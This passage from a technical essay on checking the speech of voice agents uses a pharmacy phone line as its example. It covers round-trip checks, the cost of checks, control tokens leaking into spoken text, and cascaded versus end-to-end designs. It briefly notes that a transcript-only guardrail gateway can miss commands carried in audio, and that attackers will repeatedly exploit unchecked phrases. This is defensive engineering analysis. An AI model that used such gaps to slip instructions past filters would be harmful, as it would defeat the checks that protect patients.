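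Stopping speech partway through a sentence can cause a new error. In one of Popoca Moran and colleagues' test calls, the trucker, who wanted 18,000 pesos, said "Ok" while the agent was still making an offer. The agent stopped speaking and registered a deal at 16,500. Its conversation log contained the whole offer, including a closing question that it never spoke, so the "Ok" looked like an answer to that question. If the pharmacy's line cuts off a code after two digits and the patient says "okay", the language model could likewise treat that as a reply to the full code. Braun avoids this by adding speech to the conversation history only after the listener's browser confirms that it has played.

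Checking the recording afterwards can still protect the patient's record if the second model waits for the result. But the pharmacy would have to text the patient or call back to correct the number they wrote down, and by then the patient may have tried to use it.

Many receiving models can tolerate a delay that a caller can't. A summariser that runs overnight or a recogniser that trains on archived speech works just as well if checking adds a second, or even a minute, to each phrase. Checks for these receivers can use a larger recogniser, or two recognisers, and a person can review doubtful cases.

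A machine on a live call tolerates less delay. Suppose the pharmacy's line is talking to the insurer's voice agent and pauses mid-sentence to check the next phrase. If the insurer's agent treats 700 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, as the agent in the Salesforce tutorial does, a pause that long will make it start to answer. Similarly, GPT-Live, the end-to-end model that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, sometimes paused mid-answer. The program playing the trucker treated two seconds of silence as its turn to speak, and both then spoke at once, which happened 22 times in 77 calls. A check between phrases therefore has to finish before the previous phrase stops playing, even when no person is listening.

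### What to do when a check fails

Synthesising the phrase again is usually the best first response, because many of the TTS module's faults are random. In the example, the second attempt would be ready at 1.2 seconds and the third at 1.8. Some mismatches survive every attempt, however. *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific voice assistants, regenerated spoken questions whose transcripts didn't match. After several rounds, people listened to the remaining mismatches and replaced any mispronounced text with a spelling that should sound the same. There is time for this when building a test, but the pharmacy's line needs a limit of two or three attempts. For the second attempt, the pipeline could also write out the code as separate digits.

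If the attempts run out, the line can switch to recorded speech. Ten recorded digits are enough to speak any code, and staff can check them in advance. The joins may sound unnatural, but that matters little for a confirmation code. A recorded sentence could also offer to send the code by text message. The program that assembles the recordings can still choose the wrong one, so its output needs a check too. *Ottilie* (2026), a virtual host for live shopping broadcasts, applies its safety filter to everything the audience can hear, including the fallback lines.

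Blocking the phrase without a replacement suits speech that nobody should hear. OpenAI can halt conversations on its realtime service if classifiers detect harmful content. Silence is a poor response to a misread digit because the patient doesn't learn whether the order went through. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) found that Gemini Live 3.1 produced no speech in 22 per cent of its test cases, but had made tool calls in 86 per cent of those. A patient who hears nothing may place the order again, so a line that blocks a phrase should at least tell the patient what has already happened.

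The system can also play the phrase and record the mismatch for staff to review. This may be enough for a greeting, but not for a dose. One pipeline can respond differently to different levels of doubt. *SENTRY* (2026), a detector for faked voices on phone networks, combines two scores to log, challenge or drop the audio. The pharmacy could likewise log small differences in ordinary words and require a second attempt whenever a code or dose doesn't match exactly.

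### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth running on a phrase if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · r

Here p is the probability that the phrase is faulty, d is the share of faults the check catches, and L is the loss from a fault that gets through; c is the cost of running the check, including the delay, f is the share of good phrases it wrongly rejects, and r is the cost of each false alarm.

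Take some invented values. Two phrases in a hundred are faulty (p = 0.02), the check catches 80 per cent of them (d = 0.8), and it rejects 3 per cent of good phrases (f = 0.03). Each check costs one cent (c = $0.01), and each false alarm costs 50 cents (r = $0.50). The right-hand side is then

0.01 + 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.50 = $0.0247

The check is worth running if a wrong phrase costs more than about $1.54. A wrong phrase might cost $5 if the patient has to call back and speak to a pharmacist, in which case the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 = $0.08. A slip in a greeting might cost only 5 cents, and preventing an average loss of $0.0008 doesn't justify the check.

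Nearly all of the one cent in the example is the value of the patient's time. Transcribing a two-second phrase costs about $0.0006, since OpenAI charges $0.017 a minute for its streaming recogniser. That part of the cost which comes from the patient's time would almost disappear if the check ran while another phrase was playing.

False alarms can matter more. In the freight test, the recogniser used by the two cascaded agents got about 13 per cent of the spoken amounts of money wrong. It was transcribing recordings of a person speaking Spanish at telephone quality, with some self-corrections, so it should make fewer errors on a clear synthetic voice. But if the pharmacy's check rejected 13 per cent of good codes, the right-hand side would rise to about $0.074, and the check would barely be worthwhile even for a $5 loss.

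The response to a failed check affects this result as much as the recogniser does. A false alarm might cost 50 cents if the line transfers the patient to a member of staff, but only 2 cents if it synthesises the phrase again. At 2 cents and the same 13 per cent of false alarms, the right-hand side falls to about $0.013. A pharmacy with a mediocre recogniser can therefore still afford a strict check, as long as the line tries the phrase again before transferring the patient.

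The loss L should include only harm that the check can still prevent. For a check on the recording, L includes the harm from a wrong entry in the patient's record, but not the harm from the wrong number the patient has already written down. A check that detects a fault but cannot repair it also prevents less than the full L.

The formula also leaves out the cost of building the check. In the $5 example, each check saves about 5.5 cents on average, so a system that cost $2,000 to build would pay for itself after about 36,000 phrases. A small pharmacy that checked only confirmation codes might take years to reach that number.

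A wrong dose can cause so large a loss that checking is worth the delay even when faults are very rare. If only one phrase in 100,000 were wrong and the other values stayed the same, the check would be worth running for any loss above about $3,100, which is much less than the cost of a serious overdose. The calculation is less useful against attackers, because p then depends on what they stand to gain. An attacker who finds an unchecked phrase that can change a patient's record will use it repeatedly, so a low rate of past attacks is a poor reason to leave that phrase unchecked.

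## Does splitting the system into separate modules make checking easier?

Checking the pharmacy's spoken code requires the text that the TTS module received. A cascaded system has that text because its language model and TTS module are separate programs. Staff and software can therefore read, block or correct a reply before the patient hears it. However, the developers of the two modules may have made different assumptions about the data passed between them. In 2026, developers reported that some voice agents were reading internal markers aloud to callers for this reason.

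### A hand-off that people can read

Suppose the pharmacy's language model writes "Your confirmation code is 100017" when the database has 100007. Ordinary code can find and correct the error before the TTS module speaks. A filter can stop a sentence that gives out another patient's address, and an engineer investigating a complaint a week later can read what the language model wrote. None of this needs a speech recogniser. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes the cascaded design as "a pipeline you control stage by stage".

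Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, has a similar point inside a single product. Its Thinker takes in text, images, sound and video and writes the reply, and its Talker turns the reply into speech. Qiu and colleagues explain that in the previous version, Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker worked from the Thinker's hidden states. These are long lists of numbers that a model calculates internally on the way to its output, and a filter can't search them for a forbidden word or change one digit of a code.

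The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which a Thinker writes text and a Talker speaks it. The Talker no longer receives the Thinker's internal representation of the text, and the team considers the tokens to carry effectively the same information. According to the team, this separation lets outside modules, including safety filters and document search, process the Thinker's text before passing it to the Talker. Developers can also give the two parts different instructions, one for the wording and one for the voice. Qiu and colleagues ran the Thinker without the Talker. It returned text about half a second after receiving audio, and an outside TTS module would have had to speak that text.

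However, the Talker receives more than the text. It still takes features of the sound and images directly from the Thinker, for instance to preserve a speaker's tone in a translation, and it has access to the whole conversation. A filter on the current reply therefore doesn't control everything that could affect the speech. When Baroudi and colleagues put a wrong word into the transcript of a voice sample, that word sometimes appeared in new speech. A sentence that a filter removed from the reply but that remains in the conversation history could conceivably affect the speech in a similar way.

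The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) changes how the Talker reads the text. Qwen3-Omni handled text and speech on two parallel tracks, whereas Qwen3.5-Omni places both kinds of token in one sequence. At every point in that sequence, the following rule holds:

speech tokens so far / text tokens so far ≤ all speech tokens / all text tokens

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps the division into Thinker and Talker. The Qwen Team introduced a rule that the speech can't run ahead of the text, to reduce skipped words, mispronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers. For example, if a reply has 10 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, the sequence can contain at most 24 speech tokens when only four text tokens have appeared. The speech may still follow the text closely, so a filter that needs the whole sentence has to hold the speech back.

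### Hand-offs without words

Other designers have good reasons to pass on data that nobody can read. *XBot-Omni* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third part, the Actor, which moves a robot's body and face while the robot speaks. The Actor takes hidden states from the Talker before any sound exists, which saves the time needed to produce a waveform and analyse it. It also takes hidden states from the Thinker, because the words alone may not convey everything that a gesture needs. For example, the sentence "the apple is right there" doesn't give the apple's position. The complete system began to move after a median of 527 milliseconds.

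A speech recogniser can't check this hand-off because there is nothing to transcribe. But Gu and colleagues' design also produces an explicit description of each meaningful gesture, listing its type, the hand used, the direction, the position of any target and the words it accompanies. Ordinary code could check that description, for example to confirm that the robot is about to point at the object the sentence names. So designers who need hidden states for speed can still add a readable record of the decisions that matter.

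Faults can be as hard to see in speech tokens as in hidden states, even though the tokens look more orderly. Each 80 milliseconds of Qwen3-Omni's speech consists of 16 codes, and each code is one of 2,048 numbers. The Qwen Team released the parts that generate and decode these codes, but not the encoder that turned recordings into codes for training. Chen (2026) found in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* that the unreleased encoder behaved like Mimi, a public encoder from the French laboratory Kyutai.

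Developers can run Mimi with Kyutai's own software or with the widely used Transformers library. On 512 test clips, their codes matched 99.99 per cent of the time before the last frame but only 5.5 per cent of the time in the last frame. They differed because of an unwritten assumption about length. A frame holds 1,920 samples, and most recordings end partway through one. Kyutai's software fills the rest of the frame with silence before it processes the audio. The Transformers version adds zeros at several stages inside the network, where zero no longer represents silence.

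Chen then trained the Talker on two new voices with codes from the Transformers version, and 44 to 55 per cent of the generated sentences ended in a burst of noise. Adding silence to every recording beforehand reduced this to about 1 per cent. Checking the form of the codes would not have caught the fault, because every frame had 16 codes in the permitted range. An exact comparison would have raised false alarms, because encoding the same audio on a different graphics processor, at the lower numerical precision that matched Qwen's, changed about a quarter of the codes.

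A receiving module can check speech tokens by decoding them into sound and transcribing the result. This is much more complicated than comparing two pieces of text, because the module needs the right decoder and a speech recogniser. The check also has all the weaknesses of a round-trip check.

### Markers that callers heard

Text can carry unwritten assumptions too. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 is an end-to-end speech model, but developers can ask it for text only and pass the text to another company's TTS module. In *gpt-realtime-1.5 leaks audio control tokens* (2026), forum user zaidkaraymeh reported that in this mode the first reply of every session began with control tokens, which are markers meant only for the model's internal use. The outside TTS module read them aloud, so callers heard "audio text caption quality nine" before the greeting.

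According to zaidkaraymeh, the same tokens stay inside OpenAI's speech path when the model speaks with OpenAI's own voice, so nobody hears them. A team that tested only with that voice would have missed the fault. The same report appeared on LiveKit's forum, where a reply attributed the tokens to the model rather than LiveKit's framework and advised developers to strip them before the text reaches the TTS module.

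A separate forum thread, *Gpt-realtime-1.5: text output mode broken when tools are enabled*, describes a wider set of faults when the model could also call tools. The model wrapped ordinary replies in curly braces, as if writing data for a program. It also put the details of its function calls (structured requests for tools) in the text meant for the caller, and the TTS module tried to speak them. Other control tokens appeared too. A second user reproduced the braces and the function-call data but not the tokens. The developer who opened the thread had none of these problems when the model produced the audio itself.

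Users later reported a partial fix. One of them, melindacr, confirmed that the original fault had gone but found a new one, in which the word "analysis" replaced part of a sentence. *Gpt-realtime-1.5 text output_modality* (2026), the thread about the new fault, gives the example "analysis to schedule you for a 30-minute meeting". It also contains a later reply made up of function-call fragments and another consisting only of the word "blank". One user guessed that "analysis" appeared in one of every 50 to 100 text replies, and another estimated roughly one such fault per 150 tool calls. By late May 2026, users no longer saw the control tokens, but some function-call text was still leaking. These are all users' accounts, which don't explain what OpenAI changed.

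The previous model, gpt-realtime, had similar trouble. Saurabh M (2025), in *Azure OpenAI gpt-realtime generating voice response despite text-only setting*, found audio tokens in its text on Microsoft's Azure service. A Microsoft moderator explained that the request still named an audio output format, which the service treated as a request for audio. The developer had not expected this to override the text-only setting.

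A round-trip check would have passed the greeting with the control tokens, because the fault was in the input and the TTS module spoke that input accurately. The split between modules exposed callers to the fault, but because the input was text, developers could easily find the tokens in their logs and remove them with a short program. If one part of a model had passed the same unwanted data to another as hidden states, an outside developer could not have found or removed it.

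### A written interface for the TTS module

The remedy for the missing documentation is a written interface that lists the characters and markup the TTS module may receive. A small program enforces it by rejecting everything else. In Meyer's design by contract, this list is a precondition.

For the pharmacy, the list might contain letters, digits, spaces and ordinary punctuation. It could exclude curly braces, underscores, equals signs, vertical bars and angle brackets, which have no place in a spoken reply. The language model wouldn't need to write any markup, because the pharmacy's own software could add the instruction to read the confirmation code digit by digit after the text passes the check. Checking the text first also stops markup in a patient's note from changing the voice or its speed.

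The reply on LiveKit's forum suggested removing known markers, which is quicker to set up but catches less. The table compares the two rules on the reported faults.

| Text that reaches the interface | Removing the known markers | Permitting only listed characters |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting that starts with control tokens | Repairs it, if the tokens are on the list | Rejects it |
| A reply or function call in curly braces | Misses it | Rejects it |
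| A fragment with a function's name, underscores and an equals sign | Misses it | Rejects it |
| "analysis to schedule you for a 30-minute meeting" | Misses it | Misses it |
| "blank" | Misses it | Misses it |

The last two contain only permitted characters, so the interface lets them through. The pharmacy can protect the confirmation code from such faults by having ordinary software write the sentence that contains it, but for freely written replies it has to use a guard model or accept an occasional odd sentence.

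If a sentence is rejected only because a known control token precedes it, the program can remove the token and record the fault so that the language model's developers hear about it. If the rejected text is a function call, removing the braces would be a mistake, because the TTS module would then read out the data inside them, which might include an account number. The system should instead ask the language model for a new reply or use a fixed sentence.

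The program should check complete sentences, because a control token can arrive in two pieces that each look harmless. Its list of permitted characters also needs to be realistic, since a rule that permits only the 26 English letters would reject a patient's name such as "Zoë" or the "µg" on a medicine label. The contract could allow accented letters but require the upstream code to write "micrograms" in full, which also makes the dose easier to say and check.

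### What the checks do to interchangeable modules

Teams often choose a cascaded system so that they can replace one module without touching the others. Checks tuned to a particular voice make this harder. Suppose the pharmacy's voice averages 0.4 seconds per word, and the pharmacy flags any sentence that averages more than 0.6 seconds per word. A new voice that speaks codes slowly, at 0.65 seconds per word, would be flagged on every call. The list of odd spellings that the recogniser produces for correctly spoken medicine names would also be out of date.

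Keys and labels make modules depend more on each other. The authenticated chunk works only if the sender and receiver have the right keys and agree on the chunk's fields and their order. A speech supplier may return plain audio and offer no way to add an origin label or a watermark. The pharmacy can reduce these problems by putting its tags, labels and text rules in a small program of its own around the TTS module. It then has to rewrite only that program if it changes suppliers.

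The recogniser that does the checking is also hard to replace. OpenAI's reference documentation for its realtime service lists settings that work only with particular recognisers. For example, two of them accept a list of expected words, and another has a setting that balances delay against accuracy. A check that relies on either setting may not work with a different recogniser.

A company also cannot avoid the problem by never replacing anything. According to the same documentation, OpenAI will shut down gpt-realtime on 20 January 2027 and several recognisers, including whisper-1, on 26 February 2027. Developers who preferred gpt-realtime to version 1.5 because it produced cleaner text will have to move to another model, and a pharmacy that checks its speech with whisper-1 will have to replace its checker.

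### What to retest after a replacement

A new model version can cause trouble even when nothing else changes. In *Gpt-realtime-2 splits acknowledgment + next-step into separate turns*, a developer reports silences of 5 to 20 seconds or more after moving a working voice agent from gpt-realtime-1.5 to gpt-realtime-2. The new model acknowledged the caller, then ended its turn and waited when it should have continued with a question or a tool call. The silences disappeared when the developer went back to the old version with the same instructions, tools and settings. This is one unconfirmed report, but a test of word accuracy alone would not have revealed such a fault.

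When the pharmacy replaces its TTS module, it should retest the following:

| What to retest | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Every permitted character and piece of markup | The new module may speak a symbol that the old one ignored |
| Codes, doses, dates and medicine names, including repeated digits | The new module may skip or misread different things |
| The rates of false alarms and missed faults for each check | The thresholds and accepted spellings came from the old voice |
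| The time to the first sound, and the beginnings and ends of sentences | The check may no longer finish in time, or a noise may follow the last word |
| Tags, origin labels and word timings | The new supplier may use a different format or provide none |
| The second model and any other receiving module | They may transcribe or respond to the new voice differently |

The test has to use the same path as a real call, including the text mode, the outside voice and the telephone sound. It also has to include enough replies. If a fault affects one reply in 100, independently of the others, a test of 100 replies would miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a test of 300 would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. A few trial calls by the development team are unlikely to reveal a fault as rare as the stray "analysis". The pharmacy should also keep the old module available for as long as the supplier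 allows, so it can switch back.

### Does an end-to-end speech model remove the problem?

An end-to-end model doesn't hand written text to a separate TTS module, so no outside module can read control tokens aloud. It may also speak more accurately, though Bogavelli and colleagues tested the two designs differently, so their scores don't settle this. But the pharmacy loses the chance to approve the text before it becomes speech. According to OpenAI's documentation, a session can return text alone or audio with a transcript, but developers can't request text and audio output together.

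The transcript is then a second output, and it can differ from the audio, as when the voice drops a zero that the transcript contains. *Bug Report* asks OpenAI which of the two is authoritative, and the thread shows no answer. In *[BUG] Realtime API* (2025), a developer found internal tokens, data from a role-playing game and program code in phone call transcripts. The developer suspected that the content came from other customers' sessions, but nobody confirmed this, and the model may have invented it.

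*TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for spoken language models, uses a round-trip check to measure how well the two outputs agree. Its consistency score is 1 minus the word error rate, or the character error rate for Chinese. If the transcript and the voice both give the same wrong code, 100017, the score is still 1. The pharmacy therefore has to compare the audio with both the transcript and its database.

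Testing the model in text mode doesn't remove the need to test it with speech output. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models, Step-Audio 2 and Baichuan-Audio, answered the same spoken questions with speech output on and off. Their written answers were substantially less accurate when they also produced speech. A good score in text mode may therefore overstate how well the model does on a call.

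The input has a similar gap, which matters when one company's voice agent calls another's. Suppose the insurer's agent is an end-to-end model and the pharmacy's TTS module is speaking to it. The insurer's log will contain a transcript of the pharmacy's words, but a separate recogniser writes that transcript, while the speech model takes in the sound directly. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to treat such a transcript as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", and the speech model correctly answered that the caller had had an auto accident. The reverse can presumably happen too, with a correct code in the transcript and a wrong one in the model's tool call.

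The transcript may also arrive after the model has started its reply, as OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns. LiteLLM's documentation, *Realtime API Guardrails*, describes a gateway between applications and AI models that prevents this by switching off automatic replies and triggering a response only after checking the transcript. The caller then has to wait for the transcription, and a command that the speech recogniser misses could still reach the model in the audio, because the gateway checks only the transcript.

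OpenAI proposes having the speech model transcribe the caller's words itself, in a separate request that doesn't affect the conversation. In OpenAI's examples, this cost three to five times as much as the ordinary transcript when the request included only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it included the whole session. The new transcript should match the model's replies more often than the ordinary one does, but it comes from a second run with different instructions, so it isn't a record of the first. Including the earlier conversation can help the model spell a name, but it might also lead the model to write a code that fits that conversation instead of the one the caller said.

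A company can combine the two designs. On the pharmacy line, an end-to-end model could hold the conversation and call a tool when the patient needs the code. Ordinary software would then fetch the code from the database and play approved recordings of the digits. This brings back a hand-off between the model and the software, but the model only has to pass on an order number, which the software can check against the caller's account before it plays anything.
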